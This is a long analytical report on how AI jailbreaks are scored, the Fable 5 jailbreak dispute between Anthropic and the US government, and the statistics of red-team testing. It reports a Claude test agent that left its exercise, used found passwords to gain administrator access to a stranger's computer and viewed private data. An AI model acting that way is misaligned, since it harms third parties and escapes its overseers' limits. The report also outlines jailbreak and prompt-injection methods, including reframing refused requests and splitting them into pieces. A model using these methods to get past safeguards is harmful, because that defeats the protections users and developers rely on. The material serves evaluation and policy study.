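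AI companies and the people who report to them already argue about severity. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the head of FAR.AI and his co-authors complain that companies listen to researchers but dispute how serious the problems are and decide alone when to fix them. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have to say which score they dispute. Anthropic's draft doesn't include a test of whether independent scorers would give the same jailbreak the same level, which would be easy and useful to check.

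Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects to companies owning the scale on which others judge their models. It prefers moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP already has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The article's writer is a founding member of that project, so he is not neutral, but staff from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are members too. Since then, the Frontier Model Forum's framework has moved ownership from any single company to an industry group.

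In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also suspects Anthropic of trying to set rules that its competitors will have to follow. Techzine still agrees with the company that the jailbreak behind the dispute was minor at most, though it admits that it knew little about the details.

Resilient Cyber's other criticism comes from experience with CVSS. For years, US government agencies followed rules that used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found relying on severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random, because attackers never exploit most of the flaws rated severe. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced those rules with a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system.

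Anthropic's scale doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak may be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a disaster in an agent that controls a company's live systems. Anthropic can't know how every customer has set up its model, so customers would have to adjust the severity rating themselves, as they can with the Environmental group in CVSS. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't do so, since most didn't with CVSS.

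### Does the scale work outside cybersecurity?

Much of the scale would carry over to biological weapons, where companies already think in terms of uplift. Breadth would need a different definition. A criminal hacker profits from a technique that works on many targets, but someone making a biological weapon needs only one, so breadth would have to measure whether the jailbreak covers every step of making it. Capability gain would also be harder to score, because nobody can safely test a recipe for a pathogen by following it, the way a tester can run a cyberattack on a spare computer.

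The scale doesn't work for self-harm. A chatbot that encourages a distressed person to hurt themselves teaches them nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere, so its capability gain is zero and the scoring would stop at "Informational". The harm depends instead on how vulnerable the person is, how long the conversation lasts and whether the chatbot points them towards help. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o would also have scored zero, although the company considered the problem serious enough to withdraw the update.

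Companies can't grade a model's own misconduct by how much an attacker gains, because there is no attacker. Anthropic had to rank such cases after it found a fourth incident in which a Claude model had attacked a real organisation during a test. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes the January 2026 incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the practice target it was supposed to attack. It tried eight times to leave the exercise but couldn't, then found a stranger's computer through an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have. It used a password it found there to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and viewed one person's private information.

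Anthropic said it was "less concerned" about this incident than about the other three, partly because the model had repeatedly tried to stop. It gave no CJS level and focused on what the model believed and tried to do. When asked afterwards, the model always described the computer as part of the exercise, which suggests confusion more than malice. The victim might rank the incident differently, since an intruder with administrator access can do as much damage by mistake as on purpose. A scale for misconduct would therefore need to score the harm done separately from the model's tendency that led to it, because a mild incident can reveal a dangerous tendency.

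### The threshold rule

Companies also judge a finding by whether it defeats the safeguards a model requires, without scoring the individual jailbreak. They decide which safeguards are required by assessing how dangerous the model would be without any. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this general kind, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all of the Forum's members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their policies.

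OpenAI's High and Critical levels are thresholds of this kind, and a model that reaches one needs extra safeguards. If someone later jailbreaks that model, the jailbreak is evidence about whether those safeguards are good enough. The same jailbreak of a model well below the threshold would matter much less, even if it worked every time.

Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards shows how a company can judge how serious a finding is. Anthropic introduced these safeguards mainly to stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. It relied on classifiers that work during a conversation, later monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, intelligence about attackers and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, and assessed whether these were sufficient together. A jailbreak that got past the classifiers would be less serious if monitoring caught the user and engineers quickly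 blocked the technique.

Under this rule, a company measures uplift once, when it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's CJS scale requires a new comparison for every jailbreak, so the two methods can give different results. If a jailbreak gives access to everything Fable 5 can do, but a free model can do the same, it gets CJS-0. The jailbreak still shows that the safeguards have failed, and a company that follows its threshold strictly would have to repair them or argue that the model no longer needs them. The threshold rule is safer in this case because a company can't use a careless competitor's model to excuse a broken safeguard.

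Thresholds are less useful for deciding what to repair first. If ten jailbreaks all defeat the same required safeguard, engineers still need something like the CJS axes to judge which one a criminal is most likely to use. Thresholds also cover only the most serious dangers, so they would usually exclude a chatbot that encourages self-harm, as the CJS scale does.

How strict the rule is depends on how clearly a company defines "good enough". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the leading companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear statements of who decides. FAR.AI has shown that numerical thresholds are possible by counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. It has also published a minimum standard that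 lists attacks a leading model should withstand, but admits that a model can meet this standard and still be insecure because the attacks are all publicly known.

Without a number, a company can accept that a jailbreak works and still conclude that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI did this when it released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the British institute had repeatedly jailbroken the model.

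## Why did Anthropic and the US government disagree about the Fable 5 jailbreak?

In June 2026 Anthropic, too, judged its safeguards adequate despite a jailbreak, but the US government disagreed and issued an order that cut off everyone's access to the model, Claude Fable 5. Both sides accepted that researchers at Amazon had got the model to do something its safeguards were set to block, but they disagreed about whether the method could give an attacker anything dangerous.

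### The release and the tests before it

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with Mythos 5. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to organisations in Project Glasswing. In the models' system card, Anthropic describes a test of whether a model could turn crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to break in. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's strongest public model, succeeded in 8.8%.

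The safeguards on Fable 5 had to stop the public from using that ability. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. If it is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

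Before the release, testers had found several narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* lists the results. In a public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, mostly on easy tasks, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw with an earlier version of Fable's safeguards in place.

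The UK's AI Security Institute got furthest against the final version. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, they had extended it to tasks where the model used tools over several steps, but not to a complete long attack. The institute warned that it had too little testing time to measure how strong the safeguards were.

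Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. Three days later, while defending the model, Anthropic repeated that no tester had found one but didn't mention the institute's progress.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Most of what is publicly known about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic privately sent her the report and asked for her opinion, as Fortune (2026) also reported. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

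Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

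Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) says that Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. This is compatible with Moussouris's account, because a common way to test a repair is to attack the old version of a program and check that the same attack fails on the new one. The resulting script is useful to a defender, and also to an attacker whose target hasn't installed the repair.

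Anthropic's first description was milder. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June, referred to "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and didn't mention any exploit code. If Moussouris is right about the flaws that the researchers planted, "previously known" doesn't describe them accurately. The difference matters because a known flaw may have appeared in a model's training data, whereas the model has to find a planted one itself.

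### From the report to the shutdown

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share the report, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* repeats a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump then approved the restrictions. Amazon hasn't confirmed any of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

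Accounts of Friday's talks also come from unnamed people. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it.

Anthropic says it received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

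Reuters later saw Lutnick's letter. According to its report, published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, but the company had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

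The order's legal basis was also in doubt. Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, according to one export control expert, the Commerce Department had never used before. Other experts pointed out that people normally use these models remotely, without anyone exporting a copy, and that the export regulations don't control remote access. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised important questions for other AI developers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

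*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the order in a post on X on 13 June. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is secondhand.

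### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift. Over the two weeks after the order, it tested other models on what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that was several months old.

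Anthropic concluded from this that the researchers had reached only the *safety margin*, a band of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous each request is from 0 to 100, and Anthropic wants to stop requests that deserve a score above 70. If it blocked only requests scored above 70, it would miss dangerous ones that the classifier had scored too low. It could catch most of those by blocking everything scored above 40, but it would then also refuse many harmless requests. A jailbreak that gets one of these harmless requests past the classifier doesn't give the user anything Anthropic wanted to stop.

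Anthropic chose to be cautious and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This guaranteed that people would find more of these minor jailbreaks, because blocking more harmless requests creates more ways to get one past the block.

The comparison is good evidence about the particular answers in Amazon's report. If a small older model can write the same exploit, an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get it. Moussouris also thought other leading models would find the same bugs, though she doesn't describe running them herself. But Anthropic was testing its own product while a government order kept it off the market, so it had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic doesn't say in its post how many attempts each model needed, or whether the other models had the same help from a human. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw once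 in fifty attempts can be said to find it, but is a much worse tool than one that finds it every time.

The exploit code is also hard to place within the safety margin. Anthropic is willing to let Fable 5 find flaws that other models can already find, but it makes no such exception for writing exploits. So at least one of the answers was probably of a kind the company meant to stop, even if that answer was too simple to help anyone.

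The larger gap is that the comparison covers only what the researchers asked for. They used known and planted flaws, and a strong model has no chance to outperform a weak one on easy code. Using the technique on hard targets, such as the Firefox test, would have shown whether it unlocked Mythos-level abilities. A success rate of about 9% would have meant that the jailbroken Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus 4.8, while a rate near 88% would have proved the government right. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it published no test of this kind.

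### The case for the government's caution

An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats, because they fell short of Mythos. So the government and Anthropic seem to have agreed that the public could safely have help at the level of GPT-5.5. On 12 June, the officials had to decide, with little time and no published tests, whether a method that had got past Fable 5's safeguards on easy code would also work on hard code.

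The US government had reasons to worry. Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public because it was so good at attacking software, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from that ability. A mild demonstration also didn't rule out a more dangerous use of the same method. The British institute had already got past the same safeguards on single questions within a few hours. A shutdown was also reversible, unlike a foreign intelligence service obtaining an exploit.

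The warning also came from a credible source, Amazon, which had little to gain from embarrassing Anthropic because it has invested billions in the company and supplies much of its computing power. The commentator mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, gives the administration "some benefit of the doubt" because of the warning's source and because the ban lasted less than three weeks.

Anthropic's behaviour may have made the dispute worse. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that officials would not have acted if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. Anthropic built a fix within three weeks. A voluntary pause of a few days, with a promise to test the technique on harder targets, would have harmed the company much less than the order did.

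Even so, this case supports a short pause for Fable 5 better than it supports the order Lutnick issued. The jailbreak can't explain why he included Mythos 5, whose users already had access without the cyber safeguards and so didn't need a jailbreak. Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain the order's scope and match the fear in Lutnick's letter. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, and the government has published no evidence of such access.

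One person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, and another told Axios that the government had been notified several times beforehand and hadn't objected. If this is right, the government reversed its position within three days because of a single report.

Anthropic's broadest argument was that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry, since every model has such weaknesses. This overstates what the government was asking for, because the official who spoke to Axios was concerned only with models at Mythos's level or above, and in June only Anthropic had those. But other developers were approaching that level, and no published standard set out which jailbreaks would lead to an order. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

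### Katie Moussouris's view

Moussouris opposed the order and thought Amazon's researchers hadn't bypassed a guardrail. Defenders need to ask a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm it works. She called this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". In her view, Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software, and attackers would use foreign or open-weight models instead.

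She helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" that were so broad they accidentally covered much of the work of reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Winning exemptions for defenders took years. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order she was criticising.

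Moussouris's independence has limits, because Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. Her business is helping organisations deal with software flaws, and her clients would benefit from better tools. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Moussouris herself says the signatories hadn't read the report, so although their letter is evidence of what defenders wanted, it can't help establish what the jailbreak could do.

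Her claim that there was no bypass is hard to accept as she puts it. Fable 5 refused to look for the flaws when asked directly, then revealed them when the researchers asked for something else, which is what happens in a jailbreak. Anthropic itself called it a bypass. Her better point is that the safeguard was blocking the wrong thing. If finding ordinary flaws in one's own code is legitimate work, Fable 5 should not have refused the original request, and the rule the researchers got around wasn't protecting anyone.

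### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, could use the model without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which he didn't explain.

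The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier stops reworded versions of the technique.

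A request that the new classifier blocks is sent from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, according to Anthropic's comparison. The classifier therefore does little to stop anyone from reproducing Amazon's results. It makes more sense as protection against what Fable 5 might do with similar requests on harder code, which is the risk that worried the government.

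Anthropic also reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, that is hard to reconcile with the order of 12 June. But Anthropic is the only public source for their verdict.

Much of the burden falls on ordinary programmers, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called this "friendly fire". She had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction looks too strong if the 99% figure is right, but Anthropic's admission supports the second. She added that most organisations that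 need help will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they will have to use a weaker model whenever Fable 5 refuses.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- Designated officials will get earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests before release.
- The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before publication.
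- Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power will go to joint research on AI security.
- Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

The second commitment most directly addresses the problem in June, when the government heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. But Anthropic didn't define a "significant" jailbreak or set a deadline for reporting one. It considered Amazon's finding minor, so read literally, the commitment might not have required the company to report it. The severity scale Anthropic proposed the next day was partly an attempt to settle such questions in advance. Anthropic also promised a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

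Anthropic has since moved some way towards Moussouris's position. When it released Claude Opus 5 later in July, it kept Fable 5's cyber safeguards, except that it permitted work on vulnerabilities in source code. This was less risky because Opus 5 is substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds.

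## How much can one person's test of a chatbot show?

Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the few answers that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. Many outside reports rest on less evidence than that, with only one person, an ordinary account and some screenshots. A genuine transcript proves that the system gave that answer once, which refutes any claim that it never does. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, whether the answer is correct, or whether it would help anyone do harm.

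### What five or ten tries can establish

Suppose someone tries an attack five times and it works three times. The best single estimate of its success rate is 60%, but many other rates could easily have produced the same result. A confidence interval gives the range of plausible rates, and the Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. For k successes in n tries, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

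(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 5, the middle of the interval is 0.557 and it extends 0.326 to each side, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 23% to 88%.

| Successes | Tries | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% to 43% |
| 3 | 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 4 | 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 5 | 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 6 | 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 60 | 100 | 50% to 69% |

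OpenAI's rule requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time, and six successes in ten tries don't establish that rate. An attack that works 35% of the time will succeed six or more times in ten about one time in ten. A tester who keeps seeing a 60% success rate needs about 100 tries before the confidence interval is entirely above 50%. Five successes in five tries are enough to put it there.

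The company has the same problem when it tries to reproduce the failure. If the reporter produced it in three of five tries, the true rate may be as low as 23%. The company would need 12 tries in a row without the failure to rule out a rate that high in its own set-up, since 0.77^12 is about 4%.

### When a low rate still matters

An attack that works 1% of the time will almost certainly fail if someone tries it once. In 300 independent tries, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). A criminal with a script can make 300 tries in an afternoon, so a low success rate gives little protection when trying again is easy and the attacker can recognise a success.

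A low success rate gives more protection when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. If the company bans an account after 20 failed tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of working before the ban. An attacker may also be unable to recognise a success. A refusal is obvious, but someone who gets 99 wrong recipes and one right one may not know which to follow.

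Rare failures also matter when nobody is attacking. If an assistant deletes a customer's database once in every thousand tasks on average, a company that gives it a thousand tasks a week has a 63% chance of losing at least one database in any given week.

The arithmetic assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but in real attacks the chance varies. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) gives results from a test that allowed attackers up to 15 attempts. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had that chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. It was probably lower because the model was weak in some scenarios and strong in others, and repeating an attack in a strong one gained little.

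The number of attempts can also change how a comparison looks. Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Someone who compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% would think the two models were close, but with the same number of attempts, Sol was ten times as likely to fail.

### Errors that more tries don't fix

Repeating a flawed test a thousand times makes the result more precise but not more accurate. The most common flaw is probably failing to record unsuccessful attempts. Suppose a tester tries 20 wordings five times each, and every wording has a 30% chance of working on each try. The chance that at least one wording will succeed four or five times is 46%. If the tester reports only that wording, readers will think the attack works at least 80% of the time. To avoid this, the tester can choose a wording first, then run it again and count only the new runs.

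The tester may also be wrong about which system answered, since a company can change a model or filter without renaming the product. When someone tests Fable 5, the answer may come from Opus 4.8 instead. A notice tells the user when this happens, but a cropped screenshot may leave it out.

Custom instructions, saved memories or earlier parts of the conversation can also change an answer, and they may not appear in the screenshot. A novelist whose chatbot has 200 pages of a thriller in its memory may get replies about poisons that a new account wouldn't. The tester can check for this by repeating the request from a new account with memory switched off.

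Developers can send requests to the same model from their own software through a programming interface (API). The app may add a long system prompt, web search or extra filters that the API lacks. A failure found through the API may therefore never occur in the app, while a failure in the app may come from the search tool and have little to do with the model.

Leading prompts cause a different kind of error. If the tester's question already contains the dangerous fact, the model may only be repeating it. If someone asks a chatbot to describe its secret plan to escape, a fluent answer is weak evidence that it has such a plan. Readers need the whole conversation, because the leading question often comes several messages before the answer that gets quoted.

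A model's output can also be convincing but false. The model can make up a software flaw, a chemical procedure or its own hidden instructions, and confident prose makes this harder to notice. Someone who thinks they have extracted a system prompt can ask for it again in several new conversations. If the same long text comes back word for word, it is probably real, because invented text usually varies. It takes an expert to judge whether an answer about chemistry or biology is correct, and most people who post jailbreaks aren't experts in what they got the model to discuss.

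### Can anyone compare attack success rates?

Researchers have had the same trouble with false or useless answers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that many published jailbreaks were "empty" because the model stopped refusing but wrote nothing useful. They assembled 313 forbidden questions that call for specific information and had a language model grade each answer on whether it was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

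A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, the grader rates the answer's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the program rescales each rating to 0–1 and averages the two. An answer rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.75. A method that only checks for refusals would count both this answer and a page of nonsense as complete successes.

Souly and colleagues found that earlier scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement. This was partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. A grader that doesn't know the chemistry can still give full marks to an answer that is convincing but wrong.

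In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues directly measured whether jailbroken models gave correct answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke them and marked the results. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but some reduced accuracy by as much as 92%. The loss varied greatly by method, so it isn't safe to assume that a jailbroken answer is bad. The British institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest this.

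Success rates from different tests may not be comparable. The choice of scorer alone can change the rate, as when Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7% for one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the tests count different things or measure badly what they claim to measure. Two rates are comparable only if both tests used similar requests, gave the attacker the same number of chances and applied the same definition of success.

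Press figures rarely include that information. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes misinformation prompts that jailbroke chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek 100% of the time and models from Google and OpenAI more than 80% of the time. The article doesn't say what counted as success or how many tries each prompt got. The researchers may well have recorded both, but a reader can't tell whether 100% means that every attempt worked or that every prompt worked eventually.

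A count of working jailbreaks has the same weakness. 0DIN tested its own catalogue of jailbreaks and reported that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It presents this as steady improvement, which may be right, but it says in a footnote that testing ended early because Fable 5 was suspended, and that it expects the 11 to rise.

A large sample reduces sampling error but not scoring error. Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. With that many separate requests, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. But if the scorer mistook a tenth of the harmless answers for harmful ones, the resulting error would be as large with 7,826 requests as with 78.

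### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Within two days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, an anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model was "liberated". Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that Pliny has a Discord community of more than 20,000 members and has worked with OpenAI on its safeguards. According to a Time article that Infobae cites, Pliny began publishing techniques after several companies ignored private warnings.

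SecurityWeek reports that Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was a set of screenshots and a text that Pliny presented as Fable 5's system prompt. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed that the text was genuine.

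Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them. It said the others contained general information from public sources and gave no meaningful uplift. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

A mix-up between models is plausible here. Fable usually has hand-offs to Opus 4.8, and Pliny's tools also included a modified version of Opus 4.8, according to Infobae's summary of Pliny's account. When several agents share a job, a screenshot of the final text may not show which one wrote it. Anthropic could check its records if Pliny supplied the conversation identifiers. Outsiders can't check either side's claims from cropped images.

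Whether the objection about uplift holds depends on what the answers contained and who put them together. Pliny's most effective approach was to ask for information in separate pieces that each looked harmless. The model has added little if the pieces are in any textbook and the person combines them, but it has given real help if it supplied the hard part, however harmless each piece looked. To tell which happened, an expert would have to compare the assembled answer with what a web search gives.

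The two sides also meant different things by "jailbreak". VPNCentral reports Anthropic's view that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. On that definition, a prompt that gets Fable 5 to answer a request it would otherwise politely refuse isn't a jailbreak if the separate classifiers would still have blocked anything dangerous. Most people use the word more loosely, for any prompt that gets past a safeguard. Under Anthropic's own severity scale, which came three weeks later, a jailbreak with no capability gain is still a jailbreak, rated CJS-0. If the scale had existed on 10 June, Anthropic could have accepted that Pliny had got past a safeguard and disputed only the severity rating.

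Anthropic's usage review is the weakest part of its answer. A review can find only what the company's monitoring detects, and a jailbreak that gets past a classifier might also get past the monitoring. Fable 5 had also been public for only a few days.

So the screenshots are reasonable evidence that Pliny got some answers the system was supposed to withhold, but poor evidence that those answers were dangerous. The British institute's tests are much better evidence that Fable 5's cyber safeguards could fail, because its testers recorded how long they took and what kinds of task their jailbreak covered.

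### Auto Mode: 0% and 80%

Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before doing anything risky. In Auto Mode, a classifier reviews each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In July, before the company had published its tests, Cat Wu of Anthropic said at a conference that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", as Willison records.

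Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported the tests. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

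On 26 August Johann Rehberger, who had earlier reported the data leaks from ChatGPT and Claude, published a very different result under his pen name, wunderwuzzi. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes an attack that begins when a user asks Claude to summarise a web page and ends with an attacker's code running on the user's computer. Rehberger put its success rate at 60% to 80% and said that the sample was small. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version succeeded in three of five runs. Another version was tested in two configurations, which succeeded in three of five runs and four of five. The 80% reported in headlines is the best of these three results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%. Overall, the attack succeeded in ten of 15 runs.

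The two tests used different attacks, and chance can't explain the gap between Rehberger's figures and 0%. The lowest plausible success rate for an attack that worked three times in five is 23%, and at that rate it would have succeeded many times in 720 attempts.

Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, then tried them on newer ones. This is a fair way to estimate how well Auto Mode resists attacks designed for a different model. Rehberger set out to test whether the 0% result would hold against an attack chain aimed at Opus 5 in Auto Mode. If Trajectory Labs had added his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked seven times in ten, the overall success rate would have been only 7 in 730, or about 1%, even though an attacker who knew about that scenario would succeed most of the time.

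The 0% is also less exact than it looks. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to 0.4% could plausibly have produced none. But they weren't fully independent, since ten tries at one scenario have a lot in common. None of the 72 scenarios produced a success, which is compatible with about 4% of similar scenarios having a weakness that ten tries would find.

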